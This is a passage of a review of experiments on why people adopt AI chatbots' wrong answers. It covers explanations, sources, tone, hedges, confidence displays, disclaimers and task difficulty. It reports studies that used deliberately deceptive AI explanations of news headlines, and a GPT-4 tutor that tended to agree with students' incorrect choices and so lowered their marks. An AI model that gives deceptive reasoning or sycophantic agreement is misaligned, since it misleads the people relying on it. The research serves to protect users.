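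Explanations raised agreement with Theta by about 9 points when it was right and 7 points when it was wrong, averaged over replies with and without sources. They slightly increased sensitivity when replies had no sources and slightly reduced it when sources were included, so there is little sign that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

In replies without an explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Taken alone, the 6.2-point rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation undid most of the benefit. With both an explanation and sources, people followed 76.9% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than when they saw only the answer.

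Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who ignored the links and 19.5% when there were no links. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference. But other results also suggest that people used them to check answers. In replies without an explanation, links added about 30 seconds to the average time per question when Theta was wrong and only 11 seconds when it was right, probably because people were trying to resolve a conflict. In a final questionnaire, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the sources.

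Even so, people who opened a link gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the links were unusually good. They were real and mostly led to accurate pages, so a link below a wrong answer would often lead to the correct answer. An ordinary chatbot may give broken links, or links to the page its error came from. Kim and colleagues suspect that bad links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

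### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half.

People followed wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 73.2% when there was no explanation, and 69.7% when the explanation contradicted the answer. A contradiction therefore seems to cancel the extra persuasion that an explanation provides, but it does not make people clearly more careful than they would be with no explanation.

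ChatGPT produced these contradictions while writing the explanations; Kim and colleagues didn't plant them. The contradictions affected only three questions, which people might have found easier anyway. Comparing people's answers to those questions with and without the explanations would help to rule out that possibility.

### Explanations for false headlines

Danry and colleagues tested explanations on claims that people may already have opinions about. In the version published in 2025, nearly 600 people judged news headlines, according to MIT Media Lab's summary, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*. The 2024 preprint also included a group who judged trivia.

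The researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for a set of true and false headlines. After checking the results, they kept 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. Participants rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict and could then change their rating. The researchers randomly assigned 289 people to see only the verdict and 300 to see an explanation as well. About half the verdicts were wrong.

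This design measures changes in belief, so it doesn't give an adoption rate. Wrong verdicts without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, wrong verdicts alone lowered belief by an estimated 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Most of the effect came from the verdict, but the explanation clearly added to it.

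Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that people's first ratings were mostly correct, which left deceptive advice more room to move them. Someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point if the AI agrees, but down by three if it disagrees. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison when they registered the study.

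The researchers then looked at whether the explanations were logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be true if the explanation were. One headline reported that the broadcaster Newsmax planned to expand. The explanation for calling it true was that Newsmax had supported Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. This explanation was invalid because both claims could be true without Newsmax planning to expand.

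Logically invalid explanations raised belief in false headlines less than valid ones did (an estimated effect of −0.35, p = 0.02). For true headlines, the effect of invalidity wasn't statistically significant. MIT Media Lab concludes that better reasoning skills might protect people. This assumes that participants noticed the faulty logic, but nobody asked them whether they had, and someone can find an explanation unconvincing without being able to identify the flaw. Each headline also had only one deceptive explanation, so valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines, and some headlines may have been harder to believe.

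### A warm chatbot

In their study of information search, Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned their 199 participants to a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm replies were the neutral ones rewritten with emojis and emotional words. They opened with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, users' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one (β = 0.72, p = 0.030). Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one. Yet the warm chatbot's users weren't significantly less accurate on those questions. This is possible because each question had four options, so people who would otherwise have chosen a different wrong option could switch to the chatbot's answer without becoming less accurate.

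Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a statistically significant effect on agreement only when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimated effect for right answers was nearly as large (β = 0.66, p = 0.057). Warmth seems more likely to have made people readier to accept any answer than to have made them specifically worse at catching errors.

Warmth had no detectable effect on how often people checked other sources. When participants explained how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its tone, and four of those gave it as a reason for distrust. The researchers take this to mean that warmth influences people without their noticing, but people may instead have noticed it and not thought it worth mentioning.

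The evidence isn't strong enough to settle whether the chatbot's warmth has an effect. The analysis adjusted for participants' ratings of how difficult each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave these ratings after reading the reply, so if warmth made the chatbot seem more capable, the adjustment would hide part of warmth's effect. The difference in warmth was also fairly small, because participants rated even the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.8 out of 7, and the warm one's at 5.7.

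### A polite chatbot

Pak and colleagues found that making a chatbot polite made students less likely to follow its wrong answers. They gave 196 students at a public university and a military academy a difficult quiz with 30 four-option questions. Some students had no chatbot, and the others had a neutral or a polite one that was wrong on nine randomly chosen questions. In one wrong answer, the chatbot said that Hearst Castle, a mansion in California, was designed by an invented Italian immigrant, Giancarlo Fabbroni, instead of the architect Julia Morgan. The polite version added phrases such as "With respect".

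Students scored an average of 39% without a chatbot, 68% with the neutral one and 69% with the polite one. Pak and colleagues report that students chose the planted error at a rate of 0.25 with the neutral chatbot and 0.20 with the polite one. These rates can't be shares of the nine wrong-answer questions, so they don't show that adoption was low. If they were shares of those questions, students' scores would have been slightly lower than reported, even if students had found the right answer every time they rejected a planted error.

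The figures do make sense as shares of all 30 questions. In that case, students followed about 7.5 of the nine planted errors with the neutral chatbot and 6 with the polite one, adoption rates of about 83% and 67%.

If that is right, the published sensitivity scores are also wrong, because signal detection calculates them from separate rates for right and wrong answers. The corrected averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4 with the neutral chatbot and 0.8 with the polite one, whereas the published rates give about 1.0 and 1.1. Politeness would then have helped more than the published scores suggest, but both groups would have been worse at recognising errors.

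It is less certain that politeness itself caused the difference. The polite version of the false Hearst Castle answer was rather awkwardly written and ended with the remark that Fabbroni's contribution "warrants polite further inquiry", which could easily make a reader suspicious. The polite wrong answers were also about ten words longer on average. Students with the polite chatbot found the quiz more mentally demanding but didn't trust the chatbot significantly less. Pak and colleagues think these students were paying closer attention and acknowledge that the novelty of a polite machine could be the reason, but stilted wording could have had the same effect.

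The warmth and politeness results therefore don't contradict each other. An enthusiastic compliment and a formal "With respect" are both social language, but they may affect readers differently.

### Why explanations persuade

Perhaps people respond to the mere presence of a reason. Danry and colleagues cite older experiments on "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but contain no information, such as "The coat costs £200 because that is its price". One of Kim and colleagues' results fits this idea well. Participants rated how well Theta justified its answers on a seven-point scale, and replies with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

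But explanations seem to have become less persuasive when they contradicted themselves or had nothing to do with the verdict. That is evidence against the simplest version of this account, in which only the presence of a reason matters, although neither study assigned these flaws at random.

An explanation may also make an answer seem checked. Nine of the 16 people who thought aloud took ChatGPT's explanations as a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Theta's explanations did not describe how its answers were reached, because the researchers had given ChatGPT an answer, right or wrong, and asked why it was correct.

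Participants who read an explanation were also less likely to write a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% of those who saw only the answer wrote one, compared with 27.6% of those who also saw an explanation. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, while sources reduce the effort of checking it.

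However, people don't always adopt a reply that satisfies them. Sources alone reduced the rate of follow-up questions about wrong answers to 47.1%, yet people also followed those answers less often.

Explanations might instead help only people who can test them. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that few people could answer, so most participants could test an explanation only if it contradicted itself or came with links. In those cases, they followed wrong answers that had explanations less often. This fits the account and suggests that the result could be different for subjects people know well.

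Danry and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test weren't significantly better protected from deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. But people who feel knowledgeable about a topic may not know the specific fact that would show the explanation is deceptive.

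The last two accounts are compatible. Someone who can't test an explanation may assume that the answer has been checked, while someone who can test it may find the mistake. A researcher could separate these effects by giving a random half of participants the fact needed to test the explanation, then showing some people in each half the wrong answer with the explanation and others the wrong answer alone. If explanations help people who can test them, participants with the fact should reject the wrong answer more often when they see the explanation. If they reject it less often, the explanation is persuading even people who could refute it.

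## Expressed uncertainty and warnings

A chatbot's reply can also include a sign that it may be wrong. For the coat that really costs £192, the sign could take any of these forms:

- a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but I think the coat costs £200"
- an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but the coat seems to cost £200"
- a number, such as "The coat costs £200 (confidence: 60%)"
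- a disclaimer at the end of each reply, such as "Remember to double-check this answer"
- a standing disclaimer near the chat window, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Hedges and confidence scores can vary between answers, so they can show people which answers to check, while a disclaimer on every answer can only remind people that errors happen.

### One hundred answers, with and without hedges

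Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. A user accepts 90% of the answers that have no hedge and 50% of those that do. The table shows what happens when the hedges appear in different places:

| Answers with a hedge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 | 20% |
| 15 wrong and 10 right | 68 | 12 | 15% |
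| 25 picked at random (5 wrong, 20 right) | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| All 100 | 40 | 10 | 20% |

Hedging every answer leads to the fewest adopted errors, but the user also rejects 32 right answers that they would otherwise have accepted, and a fifth of the answers they do accept are still wrong. A study that reported only the adoption rate would rank this approach best. The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls only when hedges appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

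The table doesn't show what people do after they reject an answer. If they look up the question themselves, even a random hedge can help, because the search may lead them to the right answer. Those who reject a right answer then mostly just lose time.

### Medical questions and a search engine that hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the early benchmark for hedges. Three of the researchers later worked on the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta. In the 2024 study, they and their colleagues gave 404 crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. They randomly assigned the crowdworkers to get no chatbot, plain replies, replies with first-person hedges or replies with impersonal hedges. Everyone could also search the web.

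The replies came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose the questions so that four replies were right and four were wrong. The errors were therefore Copilot's own rather than planted. For each person in the two hedging groups, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the replies, so a hedge did not indicate whether a reply was wrong.

People who saw replies without hedges gave the chatbot's answer 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy was 67.9%, but these differences from the unhedged replies could be due to chance. The two hedging groups didn't differ significantly on either measure, so it isn't clear that first-person wording works better.

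People with no chatbot did best, with 74.2% of their answers right. They reported searching the web for 92.9% of the questions, compared with 19.1% for people who had plain replies.

Kim and colleagues also analysed right and wrong replies separately, although they hadn't preregistered this analysis. Because the questions had only two options, everyone who answered wrongly after a wrong reply had given the chatbot's answer. The rates below cover all trials of each type. The last row shows how often people with no chatbot chose the same answers.

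| Reply | Gave the chatbot's right answer | Gave the chatbot's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replies only | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, no hedge on this reply | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedge on this reply | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, no hedge on this reply | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedge on this reply | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| No chatbot | 77.9% | 35.3% |

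Within each group, the impersonal hedge lowered adoption of wrong answers by about 15 percentage points and the first-person hedge by 8. The first-person group did better overall partly because its members also adopted fewer wrong answers that had no hedge. Reading "I'm not sure" in some replies may have made them doubt the chatbot in general. They were less willing to use it again than people in the other groups, and more likely than the impersonal group to attribute the hedges to the system's limits (20.7% compared with 7.4%). The figures come from separate statistical models, so small differences between groups mean little.

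Random hedges most likely made people more accurate by leading them to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of the replies with a hedge and 23.0% of those without one. Thirteen participants across the two hedging groups wrote that the uncertainty had prompted them to search.

### What hedges cost when the chatbot is usually right

The impersonal hedge also lowered people's acceptance of correct answers by about 12 points. Whether the hedge helps overall depends on how often the chatbot is wrong.

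These figures imply that if half of 100 replies with an impersonal hedge are wrong, as in the experiment, the hedge prevents about 8 adopted errors but loses about 6 right answers. If only 5 are wrong, it prevents less than one adopted error and loses about 11 right answers. With 5 wrong replies, the first-person hedge loses only about 3 right answers but prevents less than half an error. By this estimate, first-person hedges added at random raise accuracy only if the chatbot is wrong more than about a quarter of the time, and impersonal ones only if it is wrong more than about two-fifths of the time.

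The estimate assumes that people would react to hedges the same way if the chatbot were more reliable, which nobody has tested. It also counts every error equally. People may be happy to double-check ten right answers to avoid one wrong one when asking about a drug dose, but probably not when settling a bet about a film.

### From "maybe" to "certain"

Small changes in how a model expresses confidence can greatly change how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people saw the opening phrase of a model's answer to a trivia question and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. They relied on the model 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's".

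The percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be if 25 people had judged each phrase. The gap between "I'm pretty sure it's" (52%) and "I'm pretty confident it's" (84%) may therefore be partly noise, but the gap between phrases expressing doubt and phrases expressing certainty is far too large to be noise. The percentages measure how often people relied on an answer, right or wrong, so they aren't adoption rates for wrong answers. The experiment also offered looking the answer up as one of two options, which made doing so easier than it often is at home.

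*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) gave bilingual speakers a similar task in two languages. They relied on confidently worded answers about 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. The researchers multiplied these rates by the share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong on a multiple-choice exam, about 11% in English and 15% in Japanese. This gives a 7.5% risk in English, and 11.7% in Japanese, that a confident answer is wrong and the reader relies on it.

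The calculation takes its reliance figures from geography trivia and its error figures from an exam, and it assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. An experiment with planted errors could test that assumption directly.

### Confidence shown as a number

Showing uncertainty as a percentage didn't help people in the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). The researchers gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared replies, half of which were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw plain replies. The others saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole reply, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or coloured words. Participants could also open links and search the web.

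The table shows how often people gave the chatbot's answer, out of all trials of each type. There was no group without a chatbot.

| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the reply | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Coloured words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

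When shown a single score, people followed right answers a little less and wrong answers a little more. The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The researchers hadn't selected replies for the quality of their scores, because they wanted to show people uncertainty estimates like those models actually produce. If the scores didn't separate right replies from wrong ones, they couldn't have helped people decide which to follow.

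The scores for each step also made people check less. People who saw them opened a link on 31.8% of trials, compared with 55.7% for people who saw plain replies, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without outside sources, but accuracy stayed the same. A detailed display of doubt may instead make an answer seem already checked, as explanations may do.

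Kim and colleagues found a different reaction, even though both studies used the same kind of medical questions. This may be because "I'm not sure" gives people a reason to look elsewhere, while a diagram full of scores gives them more to read on the page, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show this.

### Disclaimers that never change

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the most familiar disclaimer on medical students who were using ChatGPT to make diagnoses. According to Blanchard and colleagues, students who saw the warning took the chatbot's advice about as often as those who didn't. Most of them presumably already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, many participants gave that as their reason for checking, including some who had seen no expressions of uncertainty.

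*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a persistent disclaimer with coloured words and with advice that implied an answer without stating it. In the study, 400 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated quantities in images. The paper concluded that the disclaimer best helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and that it didn't significantly slow them down. The other two methods reduced overreliance but took people longer.

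Blanchard and colleagues view the same experiment less favourably, concluding that the methods generally failed to improve people's choices between good and bad advice. The two accounts are compatible because the disclaimer helped only on the logic questions. This may be because people can find the mistake in a logic question by rechecking it, whereas looking at a picture again may just produce another guess.

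Even a warning that people believe may not protect them from a particular error. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. Blanchard and colleagues are more hopeful about warnings that describe where a system tends to fail, which improved error detection in a study by Cabrera and colleagues (2023). In the coat example, such a warning might be "This chatbot often makes mistakes when one percentage change follows another", which gives the reader a reason to check this answer but not others.

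### Disclaimers and hedges in coursework

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested a disclaimer with 199 students in a university database course in Canada. The students answered a difficult question alone, then could revise their answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For a random half, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to verify the information. The researchers also gave students one of three texts to read beforehand: the tutor's full hidden instructions, a summary of its goals or an unrelated text. This made six groups.

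The researchers hadn't planted any errors, but the tutor handled the question badly. Students often asked whether a particular option was correct, and the tutor tended to agree with them. On average, students' marks fell by 0.10 out of 1 after they used the tutor, yet they became more confident in their answers.

Students who saw the disclaimers lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't. This difference is the main evidence that the disclaimers reduced reliance on bad advice, but it falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students who saw the disclaimers also changed slightly fewer parts of their answers, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The effect on message length was clearer, with these students averaging 26 words per message to the tutor instead of 22. Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimers prompted students to explain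 their questions more carefully.

The experiment was unlikely to reveal any harm from the disclaimer. When a tutor's advice mostly lowers marks, anything that makes students ignore it will look helpful. The researchers analysed only one question before and after the tutor's help, and the same disclaimer might have made students reject good advice on a question that the tutor handled well.

Li and colleagues found signs of that cost in their follow-up to the statistics course with planted errors. One version of their tutor expressed uncertainty in every reply, as in the last row of the invented table. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A likely reason is that learners who distrust every reply also lose the benefit of its correct explanations. The researchers conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible, and that learners who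 turn away from the tutor need help staying engaged with the material.

The study also tested a less wordy tutor. Learners were better at detecting its errors when these involved logical fallacies, perhaps because less text surrounded the faulty step. Learners didn't use other resources more, which suggests that they found the mistakes by reading. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that learners weren't assigned to tutors purely at random, so differences between the learners could explain part of these results.

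### Do people get used to warnings?

People may stop noticing a warning they see many times a day, an effect called habituation that short experiments can't measure. The typical participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment spent about 20 minutes on the task and saw four hedges. Bo and colleagues tested their disclaimer on a single assignment and acknowledge that its effect may wear off.

The ChatGPT warning may have failed among medical students because they were used to seeing it, but a warning that vague might also fail the first time someone reads it. To separate these explanations, a researcher could add a new disclaimer to a chatbot tutor that students use for a whole term, with randomly assigned groups starting to see it in different weeks. If students who have seen it for two months adopt more planted errors than those who have just started seeing it, the disclaimer has become less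 effective with repeated exposure.

Hedges that reliably mark errors might become more effective over time, as people check those answers and find mistakes. A hedge on every answer should become less effective, because people learn that most of the answers are correct. An experiment with one session of eight questions could therefore underestimate the long-term effect of reliable hedges and overestimate that of constant ones.

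### Do models hedge when they are wrong?

In most of these experiments the researchers decided where to put the hedges, but in ordinary use the model decides, and the evidence on its choices is mostly discouraging. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models rarely hedged, and an older test in which they reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states a similar conclusion in its title. If a model reports how firmly it has settled on an answer such as £200, rather than how likely that answer is to be right, it will sound sure of a mistake that it always makes.

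A model may contain information about whether its answer is right that its stated confidence doesn't convey. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests that compared a model's confidence in a right answer with its confidence in a wrong one. The stated confidence was higher for the right answer only about half the time, no better than chance. Signals that researchers extracted from the model's internal activity ranked the right answer higher 60% to 80% of the time. The paper's own experiment used a small model, Gemma 3 4B, so larger and newer models may do better.

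Some researchers have found a model's stated confidence more accurate than the probabilities it assigns to its words, and others have found the reverse. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers stay the same.

People seem able to use a chatbot's expressions of uncertainty when they are reliable. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues (2025) matched the wording of a model's answers to its internal confidence. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which general warnings have rarely achieved.

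Developers can also train a model to hedge when it is unsure. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this by matching each level of confidence to a phrase that people usually take to mean that probability. To estimate the model's confidence, the researchers ask it the same question many times and compare the answers. A model that answers £200 on some tries and £192 on others will learn to hedge, but if it wrongly answers £200 every time, it will give that price without hedging.

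## Task difficulty and what the user already knows

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer without a hedge, the user has to catch the mistake alone. That should be harder on difficult questions, but researchers use "difficulty" for at least three things:

- how often people get the question wrong without help
- how hard the question feels to the person answering it
- how much time and effort it takes to check an answer

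A question can be difficult in one sense and easy in another. Many people get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong, yet it feels easy and an answer takes seconds to check. Most people also get the question about the turtle in *Momo* wrong, but they know they don't know, and checking means finding the film. Almost anyone can add up a restaurant bill with 40 items, but checking the total takes as long as working it out.

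A task can be difficult in three senses, and each could affect adoption differently. If most people fail a question unaided, many will already have the wrong answer in mind and few will know enough to reject it. If a question feels hard, people are more likely to want advice and follow it. If checking an answer takes a lot of effort, fewer people will do it.

### Why hard questions inflate adoption rates

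Suppose a researcher plants a wrong answer to an easy question and another to a hard one. The table compares the results if everyone ignores the chatbot with the results if a random fifth of people copy its answers. All the figures are invented.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer without a chatbot | 90% | 30% |
| Planted answer without a chatbot | 5% | 50% |
| Adoption rate if everyone ignores the chatbot | 5% | 50% |
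| Adoption rate if a fifth copy it | 24% | 60% |
| Accuracy loss if a fifth copy it | 18 points | 6 points |

Even when nobody listens to the chatbot, the adoption rate is ten times as high on the hard question as on the easy one, because more people make the same error on their own. When a fifth of people copy the chatbot on each question, its influence is equal on both, but the adoption rate makes it look greater on the hard one. Accuracy loss makes it look smaller there, because fewer people would have answered the hard question correctly without the chatbot.

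If b is the share of people who would give the planted answer anyway and k is the share who copy the chatbot, then:

Adoption rate = k + (1 − k) × b

Rearranging this gives k = (adoption rate − b) ÷ (1 − b), which is 20% for both questions. For Shaw and Nave's pooled adoption rate of 73.2% and a rough baseline of 55% from similar puzzles, k is about 40%. The formula holds only if people who would have been right are as likely to copy the AI as everyone else, which is probably false. Recording people's answers before they see the AI's avoids that assumption, and *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) recommends scoring people only on decisions where they first disagreed with the AI.

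*AI Knows Best?* (2025) counts a person as over-relying whenever both the person and the AI are wrong, so even the comparison group, which saw no AI suggestions, has an over-reliance rate. That group's rate was significantly lower than the rates for people who saw suggestions, and only the difference can be due to the AI.

The choice of questions can also make people look worse at judging advice than they are. Kim and colleagues chose hard questions, and people who saw only the chatbot's answer followed it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. They were also more confident when it was wrong and took less time to answer, about 53 seconds compared with 63. The researchers attribute this pattern to their choice of questions and don't expect it to apply generally.

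Whether a result counts as overreliance can depend on how accurate people are without help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The paper calls this asymmetry overreliance, but there is no sign that the wrong answers made people less accurate than they would have been alone.

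Hard tasks can also make the AI less accurate. In *Guided By AI* (2024), people explored data in charts with an AI suggesting what to look at. Of the suggestions people accepted, 2.97% were irrelevant on the harder task and 1.45% on the easier one. But the AI was less accurate on the harder task, so people had more bad suggestions to accept.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) measures how often these errors occur separately from how much they hurt performance, although its subjects are simulated agents rather than people. Overreliance rose from about 2% to 38% as tasks got harder. It was highest when a poor AI helped with hard tasks, but it hurt performance only moderately there because the agents would have done badly alone too.

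### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it isn't worth the trouble. In their account, a person can rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or verifying the AI's answer. People weigh the costs and benefits, not necessarily consciously, and choose whichever option seems better. In its simplest form, checking is worthwhile when:

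Chance the AI is wrong × chance the check reveals it × value of correcting the answer > cost of checking

If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and checking always leads to the right answer, checking adds an average of 10 cents to a participant's earnings when a right answer pays 50 cents. When a right answer pays 1 cent, checking adds only a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would study a large maze for so little.

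Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes and a simulated AI, not a chatbot. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one connected to the start. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, people who saw only the suggested exit accepted wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the route made no detectable difference to overreliance in easy or medium mazes, but reduced it in hard ones (50 by 50). This fits the account, because a small maze is easy to solve without help, while in a large one, following the highlighted route until it hits a wall takes much less work than solving the maze.

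The researchers then made checking harder by writing the route out as "left, up, right" and so on. People accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate may be somewhat above zero.

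A larger bonus also reduced overreliance among 114 people who worked on hard mazes, earning 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. In a final experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

The baseline problem could affect the comparison between easy and medium mazes. The researchers kept easy mazes only if all six people in a trial run had solved them, and larger mazes only if at least one person had failed, so the failure rate rose along with the effort. But coincidence probably explains little of the result. People working alone averaged 83.5% correct across all sizes, and if their mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong exits, only 5 or 6 answers in 100 would match the AI's wrong suggestion. The problem is even less of a concern for the comparisons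 between types of explanation, because they involve mazes of the same size.

### Explanations that help only on easy decisions

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite pattern in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the suggestion. The highlights reduced overreliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones, and may have increased it for the hardest.

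Here, a hard decision was one on which people disagreed. If a is the share of people without AI who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is:

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone chooses the same profession and 1 when the five professions are chosen equally often. If 60% choose "surgeon", it is 0.5. A biography that nearly everyone gets wrong in the same way counts as easy, so this score doesn't measure the failure rate.

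Zhang and colleagues also reduced coincidental agreement by having 12 volunteers label 30 biographies that the AI had misclassified, then dropping the 11 for which the volunteers' most common answer matched the AI's mistake. A minority of participants could still have made the same mistake on the remaining biographies without the AI.

The two experiments can be reconciled, because what matters is probably how much an explanation reduces the effort of checking the AI's answer, and that doesn't depend on difficulty alone. On hard mazes, a highlighted route makes checking easier because you can see whether it goes through a wall without knowing the way out. Highlighting the word "hospital" shows why the AI chose "surgeon", but you still have to decide whether the person is a surgeon or a physician, so the highlight makes checking easier only if you more or less know the answer already.

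### When a question feels hard

Zhang and colleagues cite research by Parkes in which people relied more on a decision aid when a task felt hard, regardless of how complex it actually was. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to reverse a moral judgment after a language model argued against it if they had been less confident in the judgment or had found it harder to make. These judgments had no correct answers, so a reversal wasn't necessarily a mistake. The paper also cites a study by Ikeda (2024), in which people with less confidence in their own decisions were more susceptible to a language model's advice.

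*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments that varied the difficulty of a task with correct answers. People relied more on an algorithm's advice as the task got harder, even after the researchers accounted for the quality of the advice and people's skill with numbers. But people also discounted inaccurate advice more strongly when it came from an algorithm than from a crowd of people. Zhang and colleagues mention a study by Cao and Huang in which people looked at an AI's recommendations for longer on harder tasks but didn't agree with them more often.

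### Difficulty in studies of language models

Few researchers seem to have varied difficulty while planting errors in a language model's answers. The closest recent experiment measures how willing people are to use the AI, not how often they adopt its errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The researchers made one, three or five of the attempts fail, always on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

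The average bids were $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be chance. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more. The bids are useful evidence about consultation, but they can't show whether people catch fewer errors on hard tasks, since nobody had to accept or reject a wrong diagram.

Other studies vary how much effort checking takes. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that people detected more hallucinations when search results appeared with the model's output, as the cost-benefit account predicts. They also rated the model lower, so companies have little commercial reason to make checking easy.

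In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers about documents were right, with different kinds of supporting information. When given an explanation from a language model, they accepted more of the answers the AI had synthesized, perhaps because these were hard to validate. But with another kind of support, which may not have been enough for a full check, they tended to reject answers too readily. Difficulty in checking an answer may therefore predict only that people won't check it. Whether they then accept it depends on how far they trust the AI and how good their own alternative is.

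### Knowing a subject and feeling familiar with it

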